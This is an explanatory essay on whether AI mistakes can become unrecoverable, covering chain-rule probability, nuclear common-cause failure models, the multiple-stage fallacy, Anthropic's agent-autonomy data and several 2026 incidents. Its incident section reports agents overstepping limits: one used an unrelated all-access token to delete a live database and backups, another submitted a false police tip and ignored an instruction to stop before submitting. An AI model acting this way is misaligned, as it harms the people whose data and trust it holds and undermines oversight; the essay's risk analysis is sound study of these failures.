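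*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth, considers a closely supervised AI system of about human ability that mostly accepts correction. Its author asks whether developers could improve it step by step until it accepted correction reliably, and gives rough odds for three dangers. A sudden jump in ability has a 25 per cent chance of ruining the plan, deception or the hiding of problems 50 per cent, and confusion about what people want from the system 70 per cent. The plan succeeds only if it survives all three:

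0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

This estimate multiplies the chances of avoiding each danger to get the chance of safety, whereas the sceptic multiplies the chances of several conditions to get the chance of disaster. It assumes the dangers are independent, and its figures are presented as thinking out loud, so the 11 per cent deserves little weight. But the calculation shows that multiplying probabilities can support either view. It makes disaster look unlikely if several protections must fail together, and safety look unlikely if any one failure is enough.

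Wentworth was not persuaded, and replied that people who measure something easy in place of what they care about are often measuring something else. He made an exception for fields where enough customers can recognise a problem when they meet it. Many everyday AI mistakes meet that condition, unlike the harm from leaded gasoline.

### Can small errors add up to a catastrophe?

The examples so far involve one error that does damage until somebody stops it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that a catastrophe could also happen without a single large error, if many smaller disruptions from AI wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. In the formula, each loss stays moderate while the recovery capacity falls. Suppose six errors each use up 5 of the firm's 50 units of capacity, and nobody replaces those units. Only 20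 units remain, so the firm can't recover from a loss of 25, which it could once have repaired easily.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2035, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and economic instability. A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, and divided, distrustful societies fail to organise a response. Most of the harm is deliberate, and AI errors only make the crisis worse.

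One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh does not estimate the scenario's probability and calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

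A more direct reply is that slow harm leaves time to act. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that without a sudden leap in AI's abilities, society can observe, debate and respond. The arithmetic supports this as long as repair keeps up. If errors do 2 units of damage a day and the firm can repair up to 3, there is no backlog. If it can repair only 1, a capacity for 50 units of unrepaired damage lasts 50 days, which leaves plenty of time to notice a problem.

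Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism of Kasirzadeh and of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and government. Jedlička says both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as people noticing the trend and organising against it.

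It is less certain whether people would notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why gradual harms are harder to see. No single event draws attention to them, AI's contribution is hard to separate from other causes, and measuring a slow change takes long studies and a suitable baseline. The paper draws on research into social media, which it uses as a guide to what to investigate, not as proof that AI has the same effects. It also accepts that a later intervention can correct an earlier mistake.

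The time available to act may also be shorter than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that choices made soon could commit humanity to a slow decline. In that case, the last chance to act would come well before the worst of the harm.

Most slow accumulation is a structural risk by Shah and colleagues' definition, not a mistake, even if it is a serious danger. Kasirzadeh's argument still affects the estimate for mistakes, because earlier disruptions can deplete the reserves a society needs to repair the damage from an AI error. An estimate that uses today's recovery capacity for a mistake ten years from now could therefore understate the risk, even if AI systems make no more errors than they do now.

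## Testing whether the probabilities may be multiplied

The sceptic multiplies the figures for the three requirements, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01, and gets 1 in 100,000. Even if each figure is accurate, this result may be wrong, depending on which mistakes the figures describe.

The rule for combining the three requirements, known as the chain rule, is always valid:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

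Here A stands for high impact, B for "too fast or too hidden to stop" and C for "irreversible". Each fraction is a share of only the mistakes that met the earlier requirements, so the product is the share of all mistakes that meet all three, whether or not the requirements are related. An analyst can take the requirements in any order, as long as each fraction is still calculated this way.

The shortcut P(A) × P(B) × P(C) multiplies the probability of each requirement among mistakes in general, and is reliable only when the requirements are independent. In *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides on reliability engineering, Rausand calls two failures positively dependent when one makes the other more likely, and negatively dependent when one makes the other less likely. Positive dependence makes the product too low, and negative dependence makes it too high.

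Even if every two requirements are independent, multiplying all their probabilities can give the wrong answer. When two fair coins are tossed, any two of these events are independent: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the coins match. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/8, but the chance of all three events is 1/4, because two heads guarantee a match. AI mistakes could behave in the same way. A firm's backups might survive a very large error that staff catch early, and also a small error that runs for a month, but not a large error that runs for a month.

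The sceptic treated the second and third figures as conditional, so the arithmetic was valid, but it is unclear where such figures would come from. A firm that logs its AI mistakes can easily work out what share of them staff caught in time. But it will have recorded very few high-impact mistakes, perhaps none, so it will be tempted to use the share for all mistakes in place of the share for high-impact ones.

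### How wrong the shortcut can be

Suppose the firm knows only that 1 per cent of its AI mistakes have a high impact, 10 per cent are too fast or too hidden to stop, and 1 per cent are irreversible. The chance that a mistake meets all three requirements could then be anything from 0 to 1 per cent.

The upper limit is the probability of a high-impact mistake, because every unrecoverable mistake is also high-impact. Out of 100,000 mistakes, the same 1,000 might be both high-impact and irreversible, and all of them might be among the 10,000 that nobody can stop. The joint probability would then be 0.01, a thousand times the product of the three probabilities.

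The lower limit is zero because the three groups need not overlap. Together they contain at most 12,000 of the 100,000 mistakes, so they can be entirely separate. Three groups must have a mistake in common only if their probabilities add up to more than 2, and these add up to 0.12.

More knowledge narrows the range. As Zio, in *Dependent Failures*, explains for engineering components, positive dependence makes the product the lowest possible answer. If each requirement makes the others more likely, the joint probability must therefore lie between 0.00001 and 0.01. The Reactor Safety Study, an early assessment of the risks of American nuclear power, dealt with such ranges by taking the geometric mean of the two ends. Here that would be

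√(0.00001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00032

or about 32 times the product. Zio notes that this method has no proven theoretical foundation. It gives an analyst a number somewhere in the middle, but no evidence about how strongly the requirements are connected.

### What a common cause does to the estimate

A common cause can raise the combined probability far up this range without changing any of the separate probabilities. Suppose one mistake in a hundred happens in a risky setting, where each requirement has a 50% chance of being met. For example, an AI agent might have administrator rights over both a company's live data and its backups. A single wrong command could then affect every customer, finish within seconds and erase the backups too.

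The other 99% of mistakes happen in ordinary settings, where the requirements are met just rarely enough to keep the overall probabilities at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01. Within each setting, the requirements are independent. The table shows the result for a million mistakes.

| | Ordinary settings | Risky setting | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| High impact | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
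| Too fast or too hidden to stop | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Irreversible | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| All three | about 2 | 1,250 | about 1,252 |

The joint probability is about 0.00125, or 1,250 unrecoverable mistakes in a million. The shortcut gives 10 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 125. Nearly all the unrecoverable mistakes come from the risky setting, although it produces only 1 per cent of all mistakes.

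The chain rule gives the right answer when each probability is conditional on the earlier requirements being met. Of the 10,000 high-impact mistakes, about 30 per cent are too fast or too hidden to stop, compared with 10 per cent of all mistakes. Of the high-impact mistakes that are too fast or too hidden to stop, about 42 per cent are irreversible, compared with 1 per cent of all mistakes. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.30 and 0.42 gives about 0.00125 again, allowing for rounding.

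The connection between the requirements appears only when both kinds of setting are studied together. Someone who studied only ordinary settings would find that large mistakes were no harder to stop or repair than small ones, and could reasonably conclude that the requirements were independent. A study of only the risky setting would find the same. The requirements tend to occur together because some mistakes happen in ordinary settings and others in the risky one, even though no requirement causes another.

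The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one mistake in a thousand happened in the risky setting, the joint probability would be about 13 times the product of the separate probabilities. If one in a hundred happened there, but each requirement had a one-in-five chance instead of an even chance, it would be about nine times the product. The example therefore can't be used to estimate the true risk, but it shows that separate probabilities can look reassuring when the joint probability is more than a hundred times their product.

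### How nuclear engineers allow for shared failures

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades because reactors depend on backup equipment. If one cooling pump fails, another is supposed to take over. Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities makes the pair look extremely safe, but it leaves out any single event that could disable both.

Zio gives the example of a component that fails one time in five and a designer who wants a system that fails less than once in 10 billion uses. If the components fail independently, 15 of them side by side are enough, since 0.2 multiplied by itself 15 times is about 3 in 100 billion. But if they all run on one power supply that fails once in 100,000 uses, the system can't be more reliable than that power supply, however many components are added. The calculation then understates the chance of failure by a factor of about 300,000.

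Engineers add a known shared cause like this to the calculation as a separate event. In Rausand's example, two pressure sensors can each fail at random, but they can also fail together because solids block the pipe that feeds both or because someone calibrates both wrongly. Failures with a shared cause can happen at different times. Damp air in a production room can damage several gas detectors over a long period, and nobody may find out until the detectors are needed.

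For shared causes that are too numerous or too obscure to list, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that strike all the redundant components at once. Beta, written β, is the shared fraction. If Q is the chance that one pump fails when needed, the chance that both pumps in a pair fail is

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

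The term βQ is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared term is the chance that the two pumps fail separately at the same time. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 uses and β is 0.02, meaning 2 per cent of failures are shared. In a million uses, separate failures coincide about once and shared failures happen 20 times. The pair therefore fails about 21 times in a million uses, while the shortcut gives an estimate of only one.

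Better pumps can make the shortcut less accurate. If each pump failed once in 100 uses, the shortcut would give 100 double failures in a million and the model about 296, only three times as many. Making the pumps ten times more reliable cuts double failures with separate causes a hundredfold, but those with a shared cause only tenfold. The same could be true of any estimate that multiplies several small probabilities, because the smaller they are, the rarer a shared cause can be and still account for most of the joint failures.

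*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates the shared fraction from failures at American nuclear plants between 2006 and 2020. It was written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The table applies several of its values, and one used for screening, to a pair of components that each fail once in 1,000 uses. Multiplying the probabilities would give one double failure in a million uses for every row.

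| Component and type of failure | Shared fraction (β) | Double failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pumps failing to start | 0.011 | 12 |
| Normally running pumps stopping | 0.021 | 21 |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps failing to start | 0.037 | 37 |
| Value for a cautious first screening | 0.1 | 101 |
| Travelling screens clogging in extreme conditions | 0.153 | 154 |

Travelling screens keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. Their shared fraction is high because a storm that fills the water with debris reaches every screen at once.

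The screening value is deliberately pessimistic. Zio describes analysts using 0.1 for every group of similar components, then dropping the groups that add little to the total risk even at that value. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, instead uses a checklist of about 40 questions. The questions cover, for example, how well designers have separated the components and whether different people maintain them. Rausand reports that the checklist gives a shared fraction of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units that make decisions, and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that carry out the decisions.

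Although most failures are not shared, these small fractions matter because the probability they add to is so small. Shared failures have become much rarer. Ma and Kvarfordt counted about 33 a year at American plants between 1997 and 2001, but about three a year between 2017 and 2020. Their generic value for a pair of components, based on data from 1997 to 2015, is about 0.02, half the value for 1991 to 2005. The count includes partial failures, in which some components were only damaged, but the trend still suggests that an industry can reduce shared failures when it records them systematically for decades.

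Estimating the shared fraction takes a lot of data. The figure for pumps failing to start is based on only four shared failures, alongside about 340 separate ones. For one type of steam-driven pump, only five plants had the pair needed for a shared failure, and none had recorded one, so the estimate comes almost entirely from data on other equipment. Records of AI mistakes are much shorter, and the people who keep them have not been counting shared failures apart from separate ones.

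The beta-factor model also simplifies by assuming that a shared cause disables every component in the group, which implies that a third pump would add almost no protection. The American data suggest that it would help more. For a group of three components, Ma and Kvarfordt put the fraction of failures that disable all three at about 0.005. If each pump fails once in 1,000 uses, adding a third would cut the rate at which all the pumps fail together from about 21 in a million uses to about 5. This roughly fourfold reduction is useful, but multiplying the probabilities predicts a thousandfold one.

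The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies similar reasoning to people. In its draft guidance, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, it asks analysts to consider how one human error may be connected to another, whether the same person or two different people make them, and to keep unrealistically low combined error probabilities out of the analysis. If each of two operators misses an alarm one time in a hundred, the chance that both miss it is not necessarily 1 in 10,000, because they may have had the same training, or one may assume that the other is watching. Sceptics who count on several people to notice an AI mistake face the same problem.

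### How far the comparison goes

The beta-factor model describes similar components doing the same job. Two pumps from one manufacturer, for example, can share a design flaw, a maintenance crew or a flooded room. High impact, speed and irreversibility are instead properties of one event. There is no reason to think that a fraction measured on pumps applies to them, so a value such as β = 0.02 would have no meaning in the sceptic's calculation.

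The model applies more directly to the safeguards meant to catch an AI mistake, such as two monitoring programs or two human reviewers, because these are redundant components. Separate experiments are still needed to measure how often they fail together.

It helps to name the cause that the three requirements share and give it its own term, as engineers do with a power supply. The worked example did this for the risky setting by including how often mistakes happen there and how likely each requirement is once they do. An analyst can investigate both, whereas a general allowance for dependence would be a guess.

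### Dangerous systems may have better safeguards

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still argue that the conditions make each other less likely, because people take more care when more is at stake. A bank keeps several copies of its accounts and practises restoring them, while hardly anyone backs up a shopping list. If an AI system can do great damage, its owners, insurers and regulators have reasons to make sure that someone can repair the damage.

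Safety rules often require this. IGEM, the British professional body for gas engineers, has environmental risk targets that become stricter as the harm grows. The target is 1 in 10 for a trivial release that costs less than £5,000, and 1 in 10 million for a catastrophe that costs more than £500 million and affects water, food or housing for five years. Between these extremes, each tenfold rise in the cost limit cuts the permitted probability tenfold. ONR similarly wants nuclear structures to be monitored in proportion to their importance for safety.

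The arithmetic strongly favours the sceptic if AI follows this pattern. Suppose that high impact cuts the chance of irreversible damage from 0.01 to 0.001, and that the chance of failing to stop the mistake stays at 0.1. The joint probability is then

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million, ten times lower than the shortcut's answer. If better safeguards also cut the chance of failing to stop a high-impact mistake to 0.01, the result would be 1 in 10 million. Someone who objects to the sceptic's multiplication because the requirements are connected must therefore also show that the connection raises the risk.

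Large losses can also attract help, as when outside investors rescued Knight Capital, while a small firm that loses its customer records may get none. When recovery depends largely on outside help, a bigger loss may be easier to survive.

This reply is probably right for many long-established uses of computers in banks, power stations and aircraft. But the fact that dangerous systems have better safeguards on average isn't enough to establish it. Designers may miss their risk targets, and people protect a system only once they realise how dangerous it is. An AI agent that began by drafting emails may gradually gain access to payments and customer data without anybody deciding that it has become a high-stakes system.

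A high-impact mistake is also evidence that the system's safeguards were worse than usual, even if one might expect dangerous systems in general to be well protected. Suppose a country has 1,000 dangerous AI systems. Of these, 990 are well protected, and each makes a high-impact mistake about once in 1,000 years. The other ten are poorly protected, and each makes one every ten years. Each group then produces about one high-impact mistake a year, so about half of these mistakes come from the 1 per cent of systems that are poorly protected.

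The chain rule needs the chance of irreversible damage among high-impact mistakes, so the neglected systems count for far more than their number suggests. Take the sceptic's figures of 0.1 and 0.001 for high-impact mistakes at well-protected systems, and assume even odds for both remaining requirements at neglected ones. If just one high-impact mistake in a hundred happens at a neglected system, the joint probability is

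0.01 × (0.99 × 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.000026

This is 26 times the sceptic's figure and higher than the shortcut's answer of 0.00001. On these assumptions, the benefit of better safeguards disappears once about one high-impact mistake in 280 happens at a neglected system. The sceptic therefore has to show that protection is good almost everywhere a high-impact mistake could occur, which is much harder than showing that it is good at a typical bank or power station.

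A larger loss also makes recovery less likely when firms have the same backups and reserves. Whether high-impact mistakes are easier or harder to repair therefore depends on whether recovery capacity grows faster than the possible damage. It may well grow faster in a regulated industry that has had decades to prepare, but there is less reason to expect this where firms give AI agents new powers every few months.

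Rausand recognises that failures can be negatively dependent. For example, two machines may heat or shake each other, so when one breaks down, the other runs in better conditions. But he considers positive dependence to be usually more relevant in risk analysis. His judgement is based on engineering components, so it is only weak evidence about AI mistakes.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics distrust the practice of breaking an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's reference page *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his argument with an example from American politics.

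In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives about 1.6 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

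A low forecast in August may still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Arbital locates the probable error in the later stages. If Trump could survive the first four, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and his chances in the last two should have been well above even. The page divides the fallacy into three parts:

- People use separate probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages had really happened.
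- People overlook alternative routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, which was Silver's sixth stage.
- People prefer moderate probabilities, so a long list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who already doubts the conclusion will be tempted to add more stages.

Yudkowsky concludes that multiplying stages is a "doomed methodology" and recommends avoiding it altogether.

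The chain rule is a theorem and holds for any number of stages, so that conclusion goes too far. If the product is too low, at least one input is too low, or the list includes a stage that was not necessary. Either error is a reason to correct the calculation rather than give up the method, since a person who guesses the final probability directly can make the same misjudgements without leaving any figures for others to check.

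Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, draws on his own experience to defend the method. Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were already conditional. For instance, social collapse and the cryonics company's bankruptcy are clearly connected, so he estimated the chance that the company would fail if society survived. He had also considered other routes to revival and thought them too unlikely to matter.

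Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and fully absorb their implications, so he says forecasts made this way deserve less trust. He also admits that his first version contained too many catch-all categories, which together gave cryonics a 75 per cent chance of failing for "other reasons". He corrected this in a later version.

Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies often estimate how many people will complete a process, such as a purchase, by multiplying the share who get through each step. He says these estimates are imperfect but much better than guessing the overall rate. However, a shop can count how many of the people who put an item in their basket go on to pay for it, which gives the conditional probability that the chain rule needs. Forecasters of rare disasters don't have such counts. The method's success in business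 therefore supports multiplying measured conditional probabilities more strongly than it supports multiplying guesses.

Others still think the method is biased in practice. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method gives systematically low answers to questions such as whether AI will take over, though its author is only about 75 per cent confident in the post's claims. One plausible reason is that the same assumption can lie behind every figure. Someone who believes that firms introduce AI cautiously will give low probabilities to a large mistake, to monitoring failing and to backups failing. If that belief is wrong, all three figures are too low, and if each is five times too low, their product is 125 times too low.

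### Which parts apply to AI mistakes

The warning about conditional probabilities applies to the sceptic's argument. Its second and third figures must describe high-impact mistakes, and hardly anyone has enough experience of those to estimate the figures well. Readers can test their own estimate by supposing that an AI system has just caused a national disaster, then asking how likely it is that the system's owners had tested their backups. If the new figure is much lower than the original, the original wasn't properly conditional.

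The warning about alternative routes applies only in part. An unrecoverable mistake must by definition meet all three requirements, but it can meet a requirement in more than one way. For example, a mistake could escape control through speed, concealment or a moderate amount of both. The estimate has to include all of these ways.

The warning about long lists hardly applies with only three stages. Six even chances can make a likely event look remote, but three still leave a probability of 1 in 8. To reach 1 in 100,000 in three stages, the sceptic has to commit to small numbers such as 0.01, so reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain the result. The greater danger is that the figures are more extreme than the evidence supports. A sceptic could bring the problem back by splitting the requirements into more stages, such as failing to notice the mistake, failing to understand it,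 failing to switch off the system, having no backup and getting no outside help. This is legitimate as long as the probability of each new stage assumes that the earlier ones have happened. For instance, once staff have failed to notice a mistake, the chance that they will fail to switch off the system in time is close to 1.

Critics of the sceptic can make the reverse error. Listing alternative routes can inflate an estimate just as listing necessary stages can shrink it, as the title of *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Suppose a critic thinks of ten ways in which an AI mistake could become unrecoverable within a decade and gives each a 5 per cent chance. Adding them gives 50 per cent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is only about 40 per cent, because some could occur together. The larger problem is that 5 per cent may be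 the lowest figure that felt reasonable for each route. If the true figure for each were 0.1 per cent, the total would be about 1 per cent.

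## Checking usage data and incident reports for requirements that occur together

Testing the sceptic's multiplication on real AI systems requires knowing how many high-impact mistakes are too fast or too hidden to stop, and how many of those are irreversible. Two kinds of record come close to showing this. AI companies can count what agents do in ordinary use, which gives a reliable total to divide by, but most of those actions go well, so the figures contain little about harm. Public collections of incidents describe harm in more detail, but nobody knows how many mistakes they leave out.

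### A million agent actions

The best denominator comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build Claude models into their products. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means an error would have no consequences and 10 means it could do substantial harm. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, or how independently the agent seemed to be working. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

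The headline results support the sceptic's view. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, 73 per cent appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80 per cent seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

These are separate probabilities, but the estimate requires the probability that the conditions occur together. In a million such actions, about 8,000 would be irreversible and 270,000 would have no human involved. If the two features were independent, about 2,160 actions would have both, but the same totals allow any number from zero to 8,000. It would also be wrong to multiply the failure rates of the human and the safeguard as if they were two separate layers of protection, because human approval can count towards both figures.

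Anthropic's plot of the clusters comes closer to showing how often high risk and high autonomy occur together. Risk scores are mostly low while autonomy scores vary widely, and the area where both are high is "sparsely populated but not empty". In one cluster there, which averages 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, agents plant hidden code to steal access keys. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest clusters are security tests.

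Other clusters fit the view that people watch more closely when more is at stake. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automated cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. However, Anthropic picked these examples because they were extreme on one score, and clusters chosen that way will usually be closer to average on the other.

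Another result suggests that people supervise harder work less closely. Humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. The share with no human involvement was therefore about two and a half times as high on the complex tasks, at 33 per cent compared with 13. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical on long jobs, and that complex work may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

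A task's complexity is a poor measure of its impact, though. The study's examples of complex tasks include finding unknown security flaws, which could be very dangerous, and writing a compiler, which usually isn't. Fewer approvals may not mean less supervision either. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The agent also stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These interruptions and questions could make up for the loss of step-by-step approval, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes users caught in time.

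### What scores for single actions cannot show

Claude judged each call from its immediate context and often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. Claude may also have missed some human involvement, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work at a stage that Anthropic can't see.

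Averaging hides the few high-risk calls in a cluster. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 calls, of which 990 score 2 for risk and ten score 9. Its average is 2.07, so it appears among the harmless clusters on the plot. To protect privacy, Anthropic also drops clusters with too few calls or customers, which could exclude a dangerous use that only two or three firms have tried.

Scoring calls separately also misses any harm that depends on their order. For example, an agent might replace one configuration file with another and later run a routine clean-up, which deletes the wrong system because of the replacement. Each step could look harmless on its own. Anthropic has no reliable way to link calls on its public API into a single session.

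"Irreversible" also has a narrower meaning here than in the estimate. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which can't be undone but seldom causes harm that people can't recover from. Conversely, a command to delete files can look reversible when no backups exist. Whether the files can be restored may depend on how a hosting company stores its copies, which the agent's transcript may not show.

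Finally, the study counts actions, most of which are not mistakes. Irreversible actions would make up the same low share of mistakes only if agents erred as often on them as on other actions. Agents might err less often on irreversible actions, because users reserve them for well-tested agents, or more often, because agents get less practice at them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. Its live database disappeared in the spring of 2026 because of a coding agent in the editor Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, although some news reports give the following day. A report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026) and an account from Railway, the company that hosted the data, give this sequence:

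1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials.
2. It did not stop to ask for help, and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It searched the company's code and found an access token, which works as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave access to everything in the account.
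4. It sent a single deletion command. Within nine seconds the live database was gone, together with the backups stored with it.
5. PocketOS and its customers faced about 30 hours of disruption. The founder wrote at the time that the newest backup he could still recover was three months old.
6. Railway recovered the database.

The early reports of permanent loss were wrong. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account from April 29, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was running again "with all their data".

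The token mainly determined how much damage was possible. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or one environment, and a token for the staging environment could not have given access to the live data. Abdelwahab concedes that the company's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The API deleted it immediately, along with the backups, and offered no way to reverse the command. One call therefore reached valuable data, finished before anyone could react and removed the customer's usual means of repair. In the earlier calculation, multiplying separate probabilities gave too low a result because of a common cause like this.

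The customer got its data back because Railway held copies that the agent's command had not destroyed. Abdelwahab says the command made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. He doesn't say which copy the engineers restored. Either way, recovery depended on Railway having more access to the storage system than the customer did.

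That outer layer doesn't cover every deletion. In a post on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same rescue after a database command had removed the tables inside a live database. The reply was that the two scenarios were "very different". Such a command empties the database but leaves the storage volume in place, so a delay on deleting volumes doesn't prevent it.

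Railway has since changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours, and it has added a delay for backups too. The owner now has 48 hours to notice and cancel a deletion, rather than nine seconds. In the loss formula, a deletion therefore counts as preventable damage instead of immediate damage.

Whether this was purely a mistake is debatable. Some of the harm came from facts about Railway's system that the agent may not have known, such as the missing delay and the link between the volume and its backups. But nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and it went beyond its task by using a credential it had found elsewhere. Under Shah and colleagues' test, a trained tendency to push past an obstacle is an intrinsic reason, so that part of the failure would be misalignment. Someone counting only pure mistakes might leave out PocketOS, even though it is among the clearest examples of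 how the requirements can occur together.

### Four other incidents

A deletion two months earlier is easier to class as a mistake. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a stored record of what exists. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

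Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the Terraform record on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing system as missing and started to build a duplicate. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and fetched the old record so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked the old record and replaced the current one with it. It then proposed a Terraform command that destroys everything in the record, saying this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought the proposal was logical and let the command run.

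The command removed two and a half years of homework, projects and course results, along with every snapshot he could see. AWS staff found another snapshot, invisible to him, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded to a support plan with faster responses, which added about 10 per cent to his cloud costs.

A human was involved at almost every stage of this incident, so it would probably fall within the 73 per cent in Anthropic's study. Grigorev could have stopped the command, but he lacked the information that would have given him a reason to. Human involvement is therefore a weak measure of whether someone can stop a mistake in time.

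The false tip to the Philadelphia police was well hidden but did very little harm. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall seeing a person "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions barred logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not rule out forms.

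Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that the model was creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. As at Railway, the harm depended partly on a missing confirmation step.

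In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a television competition, after the production company gave it access to a server. The backup system also failed. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the raw footage survived, but hundreds of people had to edit the season again, and the premiere moved from November 22 to some time in 2027. The AI's role is in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor".

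The smallest case happened a month later. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message that Claude had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

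The table applies the three requirements to PocketOS and these four cases, at the scale of the person or organisation affected.

| Incident | High impact? | Too fast or too hidden to stop? | Irreversible? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, about 30 hours of disruption | Yes, it took nine seconds | No, though it appeared so at first | Copies held by Railway |
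| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Yes, the whole platform and its data | Partly: the owner saw the command but not the danger | No, though it appeared so at first | A snapshot held by AWS |
| False police tip, July 2026 | No | Yes, hidden for 72 days | No known lasting harm | A spam filter |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (AI's role disputed) | Yes, hundreds of days of work | Apparently, since nobody stopped it | The edit was; the season was not | Raw footage |
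| Law professor's notes, November 2026 | No | Yes, finished before he returned from lunch | No | Files in Dropbox |

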